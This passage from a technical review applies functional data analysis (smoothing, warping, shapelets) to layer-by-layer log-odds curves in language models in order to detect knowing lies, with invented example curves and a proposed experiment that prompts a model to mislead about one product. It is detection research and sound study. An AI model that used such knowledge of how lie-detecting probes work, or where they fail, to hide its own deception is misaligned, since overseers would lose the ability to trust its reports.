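The fitted curve can be differentiated. If x is the log-odds of one answer over another, x′ is how fast the log-odds change at each depth. Derivatives need more smoothing than the curve itself, so to estimate the second derivative, Ramsay and Silverman penalise the fourth derivative. They tested this on simulated growth records with 31 heights per child, about as many readings as the 33 hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B. The estimates of acceleration were good in the middle years but of little use before age 3 or after age 16. To estimate acceleration at age 10, the method used heights from ages 7 to 13.

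Both limits matter for detecting lies. Estimates are worst near the ends of the curve, and if the hypothesis is right, a false answer should finish replacing the true one in the final layers. A derivative that uses a dozen neighbouring readings also can't locate a change to within a layer or two.

### Components and weight functions

Once every input has a curve, the next step is to compute the mean curve μ(t) and the covariance function C(s, t), which measures how values at depths s and t vary together. Functional principal components are the curves φₖ that satisfy

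∫ C(s, t) φₖ(s) ds = νₖ φₖ(t)

where νₖ is the amount of variation that the component accounts for. Each input's curve is then the mean plus a mixture of components:

Xᵢ(t) = μ(t) + Σ Aᵢₖ φₖ(t), with Aᵢₖ = ∫ (Xᵢ(t) − μ(t)) φₖ(t) dt

The scores Aᵢₖ summarise the curve in a few numbers. Wang, Chiou and Müller (2015) note in *Review of Functional Data Analysis* that no other basis with the same number of components accounts for more of the variation.

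A functional classifier uses labels as well. In the logistic version, the log-odds that an answer is a lie are

γ₀ + ∫ γ(t) X(t) dt

The weight function γ(t) is positive at depths where a high curve points towards a lie and negative where it points away from one.

The three invented curves from the first section illustrate this. They all end at −3, so the endpoint can't separate them, but we can also score them with two weight functions that ignore the endpoint. The first, "level", has a weight of 1 at depths 0.4 and 0.6 and 0 elsewhere. The second, "fall", adds a weight of −2 at depth 0.8, so it measures how much the true answer's lead drops between the middle layers and depth 0.8. With the trapezoid rule, the fall score of the knowing falsehood is 0.2 × (2 + 2 + 2) = 1.2. The last column gives each curve's score on the first principal component.

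| Invented curve | Level | Fall | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing falsehood | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.42 |
| Honest mistake | −0.9 | 0.3 | −1.46 |
| Confabulation | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.04 |

The level score separates all three curves, while the fall score separates only the knowing falsehood and gives the other two the same value. The fall score's weights add up to zero, so it stays the same if the readout is too high by the same amount at all three depths, whereas the level score changes.

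The first component is close to the level weights. Its values at the six depths are 0, 0.35, 1.39, 1.56, 0.71 and 0, and it accounts for 97% of the variation. It is zero at both ends because the three curves agree there. The calculation used no labels, and it found a useful direction only because these curves differ solely in the kind of falsehood. In real data, the largest differences between curves might come from the topic or the length of the question, and the difference between a lie and a mistake could be in a component so small that an analyst would discard it.

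*Deep Learning for Functional Data Analysis with Adaptive Basis Layers* (Yao, Mueller and Wang, 2021) addresses this problem by having a neural network learn the weight functions from the labels. An optional penalty, ∫ |γ(t)| dt, pushes a weight function towards zero wherever the curve doesn't help predict the label. Applied to a language model, the penalty would show which range of layers a lie detector relies on.

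### Without smoothing, the order of the layers doesn't matter

Suppose that all the curves come from the same evenly spaced layers and nobody smooths them. The integral in the equation for the components then becomes a sum. With a spacing of Δ between layers,

Δ Σⱼ C(tᵢ, tⱼ) φ(tⱼ) = ν φ(tᵢ)

Dividing by Δ gives the equation for the ordinary principal components of the covariance matrix. The component curves are the same apart from a constant factor, and all the scores change by a factor of √Δ, which doesn't affect comparisons between inputs. (The trapezoid rule gives half weight to the first and last layers, so it produces slightly different components if the curves vary there.) The functional classifier likewise becomes an ordinary logistic regression with one weight per layer.

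Ordinary principal component analysis ignores the order of the layers, so shuffling them in the same way for every input would leave each input's scores unchanged. Logistic regression's predictions would also stay the same, with or without the usual penalty on large weights. These methods can use a high value at layer 12 and a low value at layer 25, but they don't use the fact that layers 12 and 13 are neighbours. A roughness penalty adds this information by penalising weight functions that jump between neighbouring layers.

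The practical benefit is fewer parameters. Thind, Multani and Cao (2020), in *Neural Networks as Functional Classifiers*, point out that a weight function built from M basis functions needs M weights, however many readings the curve has. With 8 basis functions, a classifier for Llama 3.1 8B would have 9 parameters, including the offset, instead of 34. That could help when a researcher has only a hundred verified lies to learn from. The advantage should shrink with many thousands, because a classifier can then estimate a separate weight for each layer well enough.

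Functional data analysis can also use one basis for curves from models with different numbers of layers. This assumes that layers at the same relative depth play the same role in each model, but aligning the curves can relax that assumption.

### When smoothing helps and when it hides a jump

A three-layer moving average is cruder than a spline but shows the trade-off in smoothing. If each reading has independent noise, averaging three of them divides the noise by √3, or about 1.7. A plateau at least three layers wide keeps its full height in the centre, so it stands out more. A spike at a single layer shrinks by two thirds, more than the noise does, so it becomes harder to see. A jump from 0 to 1 between two neighbouring layers becomes three steps of a third each.

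Ramsay and Silverman give an example using data from an oil refinery, where a measurement stayed flat and then turned sharply upwards. They compared three estimates of its rate of change. The smoothest missed both the sharp turn and the peak, while the roughest fluctuated wildly over the flat stretch.

Running the same text through the same language model gives essentially the same hidden states each time, so the noise in a trajectory comes mostly from the readout. Because each layer's probe is fitted separately from limited data, each is slightly wrong in a different way. Smoothing across layers can average out some of these errors. But if the probe at layer 17 reads 0.3 too high for every input, subtracting the mean curve removes the error completely, while smoothing only spreads it over the neighbouring layers.

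Smoothing makes less sense for the logit lens, which involves no fitting. A sharp change in its curve could come from a flaw in the lens, but it could also mark the layer where the model switches answers. Rana found a real change this abrupt between layers 14 and 15 of Llama-3.1-8B.

An analyst can let the spline break at a jump by placing several knots at that layer, but this works only if the jump falls at the same layer for every input.

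Gertheiss, Rügamer and colleagues (2023), in *Functional Data Analysis*, warn that smoothing can fail when a curve has only a few points, and that treating the smoothed curve as the data ignores the uncertainty in the estimate. Ramsay and Silverman (2005), in *Regularized principal components analysis*, describe an alternative that smooths the principal components rather than the readings. This pools information from all the inputs, so a spike that occurs at the same layer in many of them is more likely to survive.

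### The closest application: unfamiliar images

Dadalto, Colombo and colleagues (2023), in *A Functional Data Perspective and Baseline On Multi-Layer Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used curves across layers to detect images unlike those an image classifier was trained on. A network trained to recognise a thousand kinds of object will assign one of those labels to anything, including a photograph of bare fabric, so a warning is useful. Their method works as follows:

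1. At each layer, average the feature vectors of all training images in a class. This gives one prototype per class and layer.
2. For a new image, project its feature vector at each layer onto every prototype, and average the projections, weighting each class by the probability that the network finally assigns to it. The result is one number per layer:

   dₗ = Σ_y p(y) ‖zₗ‖ cos(zₗ, μₗ,y)

   where zₗ is the image's feature vector and μₗ,y is the prototype of class y.
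3. Divide each number by the largest value that any training image reached at that layer.
4. Multiply the resulting curve, layer by layer, by the average curve of the training images, and add up the products. A low total marks the image as unfamiliar.

The method needs no examples of unfamiliar images. Dadalto and colleagues tested it on five networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million labelled photographs. The unfamiliar images came from four other collections, one of plants and animals, two of scenes, and one of textures. They compared the method with twelve existing ones, most of which use only the last or second-to-last layer. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the four collections.

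| Network | Points per curve | Curve method | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6 | 0.945 | 0.930 |
| DenseNet-121 | 6 | 0.932 | 0.894 |
| BiT-S-101 | 5 | 0.900 | 0.853 |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 9 | 0.878 | 0.822 |
| ViT-B/16 | 15 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

The gains on the first four networks are substantial, but for two of them they are smaller than the paper's text suggests. For BiT-S-101, Dadalto and colleagues report a lead of 0.054 over the GradNorm method, but the IGEOOD method did better than GradNorm, and the lead over IGEOOD is 0.047. For MobileNetV3 they report a gain of 0.092, but the lead over the best alternative is 0.056. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the curve method caught 74.5% of unfamiliar ones on ResNet-50, compared with 67.8% for the best alternative. It also did best on a smaller test with a ResNet-18 network and the CIFAR-10 collection,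 with an average AUROC of 0.968 against 0.944.

The method fell behind only on ViT-B/16, the one transformer tested and therefore the network most like a language model. Replacing the projection with a Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how spread out the features are in each direction, raised the AUROC there to 0.888, just above the best alternative.

On DenseNet-121, using the whole curve instead of only the score at the second-to-last layer raised the AUROC from 0.905 to 0.924. The gain came mainly from textures, where the AUROC rose from 0.907 to 0.975. On plants and animals, the single layer did better, at 0.952 against 0.928. Dadalto and colleagues did not report whether another single layer would have done better than the second-to-last.

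They also tested four general outlier-detection methods on the same layer scores, and these reached only 0.80 to 0.87. They suggest that these methods failed because they miss the sequential dependence between layers. But the curve method doesn't use the sequence either. Its final score is a fixed weighted sum of the layer scores, which they describe as equivalent to a linear model, and shuffling the layers would leave it unchanged. A simpler explanation is that the general methods flag unusually high scores as well as low ones, whereas unfamiliar images mostly score low.

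For the same reason, the method can miss differences in shape. Gertheiss and colleagues distinguish curves that are unusual in height from those that are unusual in shape. Suppose the average training curve is 1 at all four of its points. A curve with the values 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 1.5 has a different shape but the same total, 4. A lie might differ from an honest answer in shape but not in total.

The results above do not use smoothing. When Dadalto and colleagues measured every convolutional layer in two of the networks, the curves became too noisy to be useful. They proposed smoothing the curves with a polynomial filter but gave no detection scores for the smoothed version. The study is good evidence that combining layers can help, but it provides little evidence about the tools specific to functional data analysis.

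### Related methods for language models

Researchers have used other tools to analyse signals across the layers of language models. HSAD, a method from *LLM Hallucination Detection* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2025), comes closest to functional data analysis. It records four vectors at every layer: the attention block's output, the residual stream after that output is added, the feed-forward block's output, and the residual stream at the end of the layer. In a 32-layer model, this gives a sequence of 128 values for each coordinate. HSAD uses a Fourier transform to split each sequence into waves of different frequencies and keeps the height of the strongest wave, ignoring the constant part. A small neural network then classifies the answer from these heights.

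On four question sets, HSAD had AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.87 with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.63 to 0.80 for the best of ten alternatives. With Qwen2.5-7B, HSAD had 0.83 to 0.95, compared with 0.66 to 0.81. However, HSAD learns from labelled answers, and none of the alternatives is an ordinary probe trained on the same labels, so much of HSAD's lead could come from the labels.

It is also unclear whether HSAD measures how the computation develops with depth. Its sequence alternates between the residual stream and the usually much smaller output of a single block, so even a coordinate that stays constant in the residual stream would zigzag. That zigzag might be the strongest wave, and its height would then mostly reflect the coordinate's average size. A wave's height also doesn't show where in the sequence a change happened. Li and colleagues found that the Fourier version beat one that used each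 coordinate's maximum, but a comparison with the average over layers would be more informative.

Two more recent methods keep information from many layers, though both look for hallucinations rather than lies. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) computes statistics such as the length and spread of the hidden state at each sampled layer and keeps them in order of depth. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) uses patterns learned from unlabelled activations to compress a table of hidden states, with layers along one side and tokens along the other. This compression is related to principal components analysis and, like it, can learn from far more data than anyone has labelled.

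### An experiment on honesty

A direct test would compare knowing falsehoods with honest mistakes and confabulations. All of these answers are false, so a detector could not succeed merely by recognising errors. Both groups of answers should also come from the same prompts, so that a detector could not succeed by recognising an instruction to lie. One way to do this is to give the model a role with a reason to mislead about one product but not others. Asking the questions plainly and in different words would then confirm that the false answers about that product are knowing falsehoods, and that those about the others are not failures to recall something the model knows. Rotating the product across runs would prevent a detector from succeeding by recognising the topic.

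For the curve, a suitable readout is the log-odds of the stated answer over its strongest competitor, since it doesn't require knowing the truth. With Llama 3.1 8B this gives 33 readings per answer. The researchers would then train four classifiers on the same answers, keeping all questions about one fact on the same side of the split:

- a logistic regression on the single layer that works best in the training data;
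- a logistic regression on all 33 readings, with a penalty on large weights;
- a functional logistic regression, with a roughness penalty on its weight function;
- the same functional regression after shuffling the layers in one fixed order for every input.

Comparing the second and third classifiers shows whether smoothness over depth adds anything to the readings alone. The fourth classifier is the third with its layers shuffled. If it does equally well, the functional classifier's advantage comes from having fewer effective parameters, not from the order of the layers. Repeating the test with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 training answers would show whether any advantage lasts when labels are plentiful.

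The test set needs to be fairly large. With 500 answers of each kind, an AUROC of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.014, so a gain of 0.01 or 0.02 would be hard to distinguish from chance unless the researchers compare the classifiers answer by answer. They should also repeat the analysis without smoothing the curves, because smoothing could hide a lie that shows up as a jump at one layer.

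## How can curves be compared when the telling change comes at different layers?

Two lies can produce the same curve, shifted by several layers. In one, the true answer might lead from layer 12 to layer 20 before it loses the lead, and in another it might lead from layer 18 to layer 26. Any method that compares curves layer by layer can mistake this shift for a difference in shape. Such shifts are likely in practice, since Gupta and colleagues found that even the tokens of a single answer can take the lead at very different layers.

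The table repeats the three invented curves for a knowing falsehood (here called the early lie), an honest mistake and a confabulation, and adds an invented curve for a late lie. The values are again the log-odds of the true answer over the stated one.

| Invented curve | Depth 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early lie | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | −1 | −3 |
| Late lie | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | −3 |
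| Honest mistake | 0 | −0.5 | −2 | −2.5 | −3 | −3 |
| Confabulation | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −3 |

Suppose a researcher has labelled the last three curves and wants to classify the early lie. The simplest approach, nearest-neighbour classification, gives it the label of the most similar labelled curve. Summing the squared differences at the six depths gives a distance of 11.5 to the late lie (0.25 + 2.25 + 9), 10.5 to the confabulation (0.25 + 4 + 6.25) and 41.25 to the honest mistake, so the method would classify the early lie as a confabulation.

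### Height and timing

Curves can differ in height, which statisticians call amplitude variation, and in where their features fall, which they call phase variation. In *Functional Data Analysis of Amplitude and Phase Variation*, Marron, Ramsay and colleagues (2015) use the chemical spectra of 40 wines to show how phase variation can distort an average. All the wines have similar ethanol peaks, but acidity shifts the peaks of the white and rosé wines sideways relative to those of the reds. The average spectrum has lower and wider peaks than almost any single wine's, and a step on the way down that no single wine's has.

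Registration tries to remove such shifts. It gives each curve y a warping function h, which increases from 0 to 1 and says at which depth to read the curve:

x(t) = y(h(t))

If h(0.5) = 0.6, the registered curve x has the same value at depth 0.5 as the original curve had at depth 0.6. The aim is to choose warps that place matching features at the same depth t.

The division between amplitude and phase isn't always clear. Marron and colleagues give the example of straight lines with the same slope but different heights. If one answer's log-odds are 5t and another's are 5t − 1, the second curve could be either 1 lower or 0.2 later, and it's impossible to tell which from the lines alone. A researcher has to use knowledge of the model to decide, for example by checking whether the readout has a constant bias.

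### Lining up a landmark

Landmark registration is the easiest method to follow. The researcher picks a feature that every curve should have, finds its position in each curve, and interpolates the warp between these positions.

For the two lies, a natural landmark is the depth at which the true answer loses its lead. With linear interpolation between readings, the early lie's curve crosses zero at 0.73 and the late lie's at 0.88. The warp for the late lie is then piecewise linear, with h(0) = 0, h(0.73) = 0.88 and h(1) = 1. After warping, the late lie's values are 0, 0.1, 1.1, 2, −0.75 and −3, and its squared distance from the early lie falls from 11.5 to about 1.

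The other two curves have no such landmark because the true answer never leads. Marron and colleagues warn that landmarks may be invisible or ambiguous, for instance when a curve crosses the same threshold twice in quick succession. Here the missing landmark is informative, and a researcher who dropped the curves without one would lose the answers that the lies need to be compared with. A yes-or-no feature for whether the true answer led at any layer would keep them.

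### Dynamic time warping

Dynamic time warping, which engineers developed for speech recognition, needs no landmarks. It matches the readings of two curves in order, and may use one reading several times. Xu, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Declarative Dynamic Time Warping for End-to-End Learning of Alignment Paths*, describe the standard procedure. It first computes the cost of matching every reading of one curve with every reading of the other, and then finds the cheapest path through this grid. With squared costs, the recursion is

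D(i, j) = (xᵢ − yⱼ)² + min[D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1)]

D(i, j) is the smallest total mismatch when aligning the first i readings of x with the first j readings of y. The alignment path starts at the first pair of readings and ends at the last, and each step moves forward by one reading in one curve or both. The three terms in the minimum are the values of D at the three cells from which the path can reach (i, j).

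The next table shows the cheapest matching of the early lie with the late lie, and then with the confabulation.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early lie | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | −1 | −3 | |
| Late lie | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | −3 | −3 | |
| Cost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Early lie | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 | −3 | |
| Confabulation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −3 | |
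| Cost | 0 | 0.25 | 4 | 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 8.5 |

In the first matching, the early lie's opening 0 is matched to two readings, which compensates for the late lie's flat start. The late lie's final −3 is also matched to two readings, because the late lie has no reading near −1. In the second matching, stretching doesn't help with the early lie's two readings of 2, because the confabulation never rises above 0. The honest mistake is 9.75 away from the early lie, so the late lie is now the nearest neighbour and the early lie gets the right label.

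The calculation is cheap for language models. Two curves with 33 readings each need a grid of only 1,089 cells.

### Elastic registration

Dynamic time warping matches individual readings. *Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning* (2026) notes that the method involves no overall rescaling of time and that its warps can stop and jump suddenly. Many applications need a smooth warp, but choosing the one that minimises the squared difference between the curves can distort them. Marron and colleagues show this with two bell-shaped curves that have the same centre but different heights. The peaks already line up, so neither curve should be warped. Minimising the squared difference still distorts one curve into a spike, an effect statisticians call pinching, and cuts the mismatch from 0.500 to 0.024.

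Srivastava, Wu and colleagues (2011), in *Registration of Functional Data Using Fisher-Rao Metric*, avoid pinching by comparing transformed slopes. For a curve f, the square-root velocity function is

q(t) = sgn(f′(t)) √|f′(t)|

where f′ is the slope and sgn is its sign. Warping f by h turns q(t) into q(h(t))√h′(t), and the elastic distance between two curves is

d(f₁, f₂) = inf ‖q₁ − (q₂∘h)√h′‖

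where the infimum runs over all smooth increasing warps, ‖q‖² is the integral of q², and q₂∘h means q₂ read at depth h(t).

The square root matters because ∫ q² dt equals ∫ |f′| dt, the total amount by which the curve rises and falls. Squeezing a hill into a narrow stretch makes it steeper without lowering it, so this total stays the same and the minimisation can't remove a hill by squeezing it. Srivastava and colleagues also prove that applying the same warp to both curves leaves the distance between them unchanged. With ordinary squared differences, that distance generally does change, and aligning the first curve to the second gives a different result from aligning the second to the first.

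If straight lines join the readings, the curves for both invented lies rise by 2 and then fall by 5. Warping can bring one curve arbitrarily close to the other, so their elastic distance is 0. The confabulation's curve only falls, by 3. Its distance from either lie is √(7 + 3 − 2√15), or about 1.5, because warping can match the two falls, but the confabulation has no rise to match the lie's.

To align a collection of curves, Srivastava and colleagues start with one curve's q as a template, warp the others towards it, average the results to get a new template, and repeat until the template converges. They then adjust the template so that the average warp is neutral. They prove that if every curve is a common shape with its own warp, vertical scale and constant shift, and the warps are neutral on average, the method recovers that shape as the number of curves grows. In a simulation where the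 curves differed only in height, the method estimated almost no warping.

Fitting a separate probe at each layer adds noise to real readouts. *Kernel-based estimators for functional causal effects* (2025) cautions that the estimated warp can be sensitive to noise, because taking a slope magnifies it, and suggests penalizing rough warps. The slope also omits the curve's starting height. A curve that falls from 5 to 2, with the true answer ahead at every layer, has an elastic distance of 0 from the invented honest mistake, which falls from 0 to −3. An analyst who uses this distance on log-odds should therefore keep the starting value as a separate feature.

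### When the timing is the signal

All these methods remove differences in timing, so they are the wrong choice if timing is what separates the groups. The invented curves for the honest mistake and the confabulation both fall from 0 to −3 without rising. The honest mistake falls early and the confabulation late, and under the hypothesis that delay is the main difference between them. Elastic registration gives the two curves a distance of 0. Dynamic time warping reduces their squared distance from 12.25 to 1.25, which makes them closer to each other than the two lies are.

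Limiting the warp restores some of the difference. Xu and colleagues describe bands that keep the path close to equal positions, and penalties for strongly stretching or compressing the axis. If the path can only match readings at most one position apart, the distance between the honest mistake and the confabulation rises to 4.75, while that between the two lies stays at 4. Choosing the band's width requires an assumption about how large a delay can be before it is meaningful. In this example, one position is a fifth of the model's depth.

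Some evidence suggests that the layer where a change occurs is informative. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) compares correct and incorrect runs of a reasoning model. The change in the hidden state from one layer to the next tended to be larger in correct runs, and the difference was concentrated in a few specific layers. These results are averages over many runs and concern correctness rather than honesty. But if the telling layers are the same for every input, comparing curves layer by layer is the right approach, and warping each curve separately would blur the difference.

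Researchers can align curves and still keep the timing information. *Combined Analysis of Amplitude and Phase Variations in Functional Data* (2016) points out that the usual analysis of aligned curves ignores relevant differences in timing, called phase variation, and proposes analysing amplitude and phase together. Marron and colleagues give a case where this matters. Children's early growth spurts are stronger than late ones, so adult height depends little on either strength or timing alone.

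For a lie detector, keeping the timing means giving the classifier the warp as well as the aligned curve. Srivastava and colleagues measure how far a warp h is from no warp by

arccos ∫ √h′(t) dt

This number is 0 if the warp changes nothing and can't exceed π/2, or about 1.57. The landmark warp for the late lie scores 0.19. It doesn't show whether the change came early or late, so it helps to report the depth of the landmark too (0.88 against 0.73). Training one classifier on the aligned curves, one on the warps and one on both would show which of them carry the useful information. If the warps alone separate lies from mistakes, keeping only the aligned curves would have discarded the signal.

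Two recent methods learn the warps together with the classification or clustering that uses them. *DeepFRC* (2025) trains a neural network to align and classify curves at once, with a loss that pulls curves of the same class together and pushes the centres of the classes apart. *NeuralFLoC* (2026) aligns and clusters curves at once, without labels. An alignment that learns from labels can make the training classes look well separated even when they aren't, so only its results on new answers count as evidence that the classes differ.

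Alignment can also make events appear to follow an order that the method itself imposed. *Geometric Latent Reasoning Induces Shorter Generations in LLMs* (2026) matches a model's hidden states over successive reasoning steps to those for a written solution, and the matching can only move forward. The paper acknowledges that this forward movement is not independent evidence that the reasoning advances, and relies instead on comparing correct and incorrect answers. Likewise, any dynamic time warping path across layers runs from the first layer to the last, so it can't show that lies and honest answers pass through the same stages in the same order.

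### Models with different numbers of layers

Comparing curves from two models raises a similar problem, because nobody knows in advance which layers correspond. The usual choice is to match layers by relative depth, which pairs layer 14 of a 28-layer model with layer 16 of a 32-layer one. Terminal alignment counts back from the output and pairs layer 14 with layer 18. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025), which describes a way for one language model to pass internal information directly to another, tested both rules and found that terminal alignment worked slightly better. That result concerns communication between models, so it is only weak evidence about where lies form.

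The hallucination detector in *MultiHaluDet* represents every model with a fixed number of layers. If a model has too many, the detector picks evenly spaced ones, and if it has too few, the detector repeats the deepest layer until the list is full. These two rules can put the same relative depth at different positions. With a target of 32, the middle of a 64-layer model lands near position 16, but the middle of a 24-layer model lands at position 12. A detector trained on several models would have to learn to account for this difference.

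Layers in different models may not correspond one-to-one. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) learns soft maps in which a layer of one model can correspond to several layers of another. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) tested how well a linear map could translate hidden states between Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (28 layers) and Llama-3-8B-Instruct (32 layers), and found that it worked only near the top of the network. But the translated states had to produce answers through the other model's output head, which often can't decode middle layers even in its own model. Middle layers may therefore correspond more closely than this result suggests. Comparing log-odds curves is also less demanding than translating whole hidden states.

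The closest use of warping on layers comes from graph neural networks, which process data about connected items such as molecules or social networks. *Training-Free Cross-Architecture Merging for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) matches the layers of two networks of different depth with a recursion much like the one above:

D(i, j) = S(i, j) + max[D(i−1, j−1), D(i−1, j) − λδ, D(i, j−1) − λδ]

S(i, j) measures how similar layer i of one network is to layer j of the other, so the method looks for the highest total instead of the lowest. The first layers have to match each other, and so do the last. If L_A and L_B are the networks' depths, δ = |i/L_A − j/L_B| is the difference in relative depth between the two layers. The weight λ sets how strongly the method penalises that difference.

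This gives one warp for each pair of networks rather than one for each input, which is safer for studying honesty. A researcher could estimate the warp between two language models from ordinary honest answers, then apply it to every lie and mistake. That would remove the timing difference between the models but keep the timing differences between answers from the same model.

### Shapelets

A lie might be recognisable from a short stretch of its curve, such as the rise of the true answer, wherever that stretch occurs. Ye and Keogh introduced a method for finding such stretches, called shapelets, in 2009. It works as follows:

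1. Treat every stretch of every training curve, at all permitted lengths, as a candidate.
2. Slide each candidate along every curve, compute the squared distance at each position, and keep the smallest.
3. Sort the curves by this smallest distance and find the threshold that best separates the labels.
4. Split the data with the best candidate and threshold, then repeat the search within each group. The result is a decision tree.

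*ShapeWordNet* (2023) states the second step as a formula, in which w runs over all stretches of the curve T that are as long as the shapelet S:

sDist(S, T) = min dist(S, w)

The stretch 0.5, 2, 2 is a good shapelet for the invented curves. Its smallest squared distance is 0 for both lies, 8.25 for the confabulation and 22.5 for the honest mistake. It starts at depth 0.2 in the early lie and 0.4 in the late lie, but this difference doesn't affect the distance.

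Information gain measures how much a threshold reduces uncertainty about the label. With two lies among four curves, the uncertainty is 1 bit. A threshold between 0 and 8.25 separates the lies perfectly, so it gains the full bit. A threshold between 8.25 and 22.5 groups the confabulation with the lies and gains only 0.31 bits.

### Short curves and many candidates

The perfect split is weak evidence because the search tries so many candidates. The four invented curves contain 40 stretches of three or more readings. Suppose someone assigned the labels "lie" and "not a lie" at random, two of each. Any one candidate would have a 1 in 3 chance of separating them perfectly, since two of the six possible assignments put both lies in the same half of its ranking. More data makes a perfect split by luck much less likely, but it also increases the number of candidates. A curve with 33 readings has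 496 stretches of three or more, so 200 labelled answers provide 99,200 candidates. The best of them will fit the training data better than it fits new data, so a researcher should judge it on questions not used in the search.

Short curves make an exhaustive search practical. *Learning Interpretable Shapelets for Time Series Classification through Adversarial Regularization* (Wang, Emonet and colleagues, 2019) gives the computation required as n²T⁴, where n is the number of curves and T is their length. For the same number of curves, the search therefore takes about 50,000 times less computation with 33 readings per curve than with 500.

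In 2014, Grabocka and colleagues introduced a way to learn the shapelets instead of searching for them. Their method uses gradient descent to adjust the shapelets' values together with the weights of a logistic regression that uses the distances. As Wang and colleagues point out, the learned shapelets may not resemble any stretch of a real curve, which makes it hard to tell what triggered a decision. They therefore train a second neural network to distinguish shapelets from real stretches, and adjust the shapelets to make that harder. In *SHAPEX*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe a shift in the field from literal stretches to learned prototypes. Literal stretches are useful for honesty research because a researcher can trace one back to the answer it came from and examine those layers.

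### What normalisation discards

Standard shapelet software often normalises each stretch before comparing it, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. This helps when only the shape matters, as with heartbeats recorded at different volumes. With log-odds, it can hide which answer leads, because it removes the level. For example, the stretches −2.5, −1, −1 and 0.5, 2, 2 become identical when normalised, although the stated answer leads throughout the first and the true answer throughout the second.

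Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small fluctuations, so the nearly flat stretch 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 becomes identical to the lie's shapelet. A confabulation's curve should be nearly flat in the middle layers, so noise there could look like a perfect match. Using the original values avoids both problems, as long as the readout's scale is comparable at every layer.

Lee, Lee and Lee (2026) also observe in *INSHAPE* that describing a curve by its distances from a set of shapelets often loses where the shapelets occur in the curve and how they relate to one another. For example, a curve in which the true answer rises and then falls can have the same distances from a "rise" shapelet and a "fall" shapelet as a curve in which it falls and then rises. Their method cuts each curve into segments and learns which ones to keep, leaving those in their original places. A simpler fix is to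 record the layer where each shapelet matches best.

### Shapelets against their rivals

Tests on other kinds of data give some idea of what to expect. *Bake off redux* (Middlehurst, Schäfer and Bagnall, 2023) compared classifiers on a standard archive of labelled series, including heart recordings, motion-sensor readings and outlines of objects. The table gives average accuracy on 112 datasets. The last column uses a slightly larger collection and gives the average rank among eight methods (1 is best) on its 44 datasets with series of fewer than 200 readings.

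| Method | What it uses | Accuracy | Rank on short series |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIVE-COTE 2 | several kinds of feature combined | 0.891 | 3.28 |
| MultiROCKET-Hydra | many short filters | 0.884 | 3.43 |
| RDST | randomly chosen shapelets | 0.876 | 4.72 |
| H-InceptionTime | deep neural networks | 0.876 | 4.86 |
| QUANT | value distributions in fixed intervals | 0.867 | 4.15 |
| Proximity Forest | eleven warping-type distances | 0.837 | 6.07 |
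| Nearest neighbour with dynamic time warping | one warping distance | 0.756 | – |

Shapelets do well here. Researchers once considered nearest-neighbour matching with dynamic time warping the best available method, but it does poorly. RDST takes thousands of shapelets at random rather than searching for the best ones. It records the position and distance of each shapelet's best match, and a linear classifier then weights the shapelets.

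On short series, RDST ranks below QUANT, whose features come from fixed positions. This may be because patterns have less room to move in a short series. If so, the same would apply to depth trajectories. But the difference in average rank is small, and the series in this group have up to 199 readings, about six times as many as a curve from Llama 3.1 8B.

Specialised methods don't always justify their complexity. In the 2017 study that Middlehurst and colleagues updated, only nine of 18 algorithms did significantly better than both dynamic time warping and Rotation Forest, a general-purpose classifier that ignores the order of the readings. *TimEE* (2026) compared methods on 128 datasets and found that its own pretrained model performed as well as InceptionTime, a neural network from 2020, and better than dynamic time warping and several filter-based and pretrained methods. It tested no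 competing shapelet methods. A researcher with a few hundred verified lies would probably do best to try a filter-based method or RDST alongside an ordinary classifier, and to use dynamic time warping mainly for examining individual pairs of curves.

### Uses inside language models

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have used curve registration, dynamic time warping or shapelets to compare the layer-by-layer trajectories of honest and dishonest answers. The nearest work in language models applies related methods to changes over something other than layers. *DeMTS* (2026) detects hallucinations in diffusion language models, which produce a text by refining all of it over many steps. It treats the uncertainty of the tokens over these steps as a set of time series.

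In *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave speech models the same questions as audio and as text. They used dynamic time warping to match stretches of sound with written tokens, and compared the two versions layer by layer. In the middle layers of two models, each layer of the spoken version was about equally similar to six layers of the written one. If this holds for other pairs of inputs, comparing hidden states can't align the layers of two runs to within a layer or two, so a small shift in the estimated layer of change would mean little.

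Text and speech inputs that were similar in the middle layers could also still lead to different answers. On 233 questions that Qwen2.5-Omni answered correctly only from text, the correct answer's lead in the last six layers was 0.135 larger for text than for speech on a probability scale. On 107 questions that it answered correctly only from speech, the lead was 0.230 larger for speech. Close alignment between layers therefore doesn't show that two answers formed in the same way.

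## Does the whole curve tell more than the best single layer?

The whole curve is usually only slightly better than the best single layer for detecting hallucinations. Much of the reported advantage of reading many layers comes from comparing them with the last layer, and that advantage shrinks when researchers choose the single layer well. There are exceptions, and there is too little evidence to settle the question for lies, which are statements the model knows to be false.

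### What a curve has to beat

To show that the shape of a curve matters, a study needs to compare four classifiers:

- one that reads only the endpoint;
- one that reads the best single layer, chosen on data separate from the test set;
- one that reads all layers but ignores their order;
- one that reads all layers in order.

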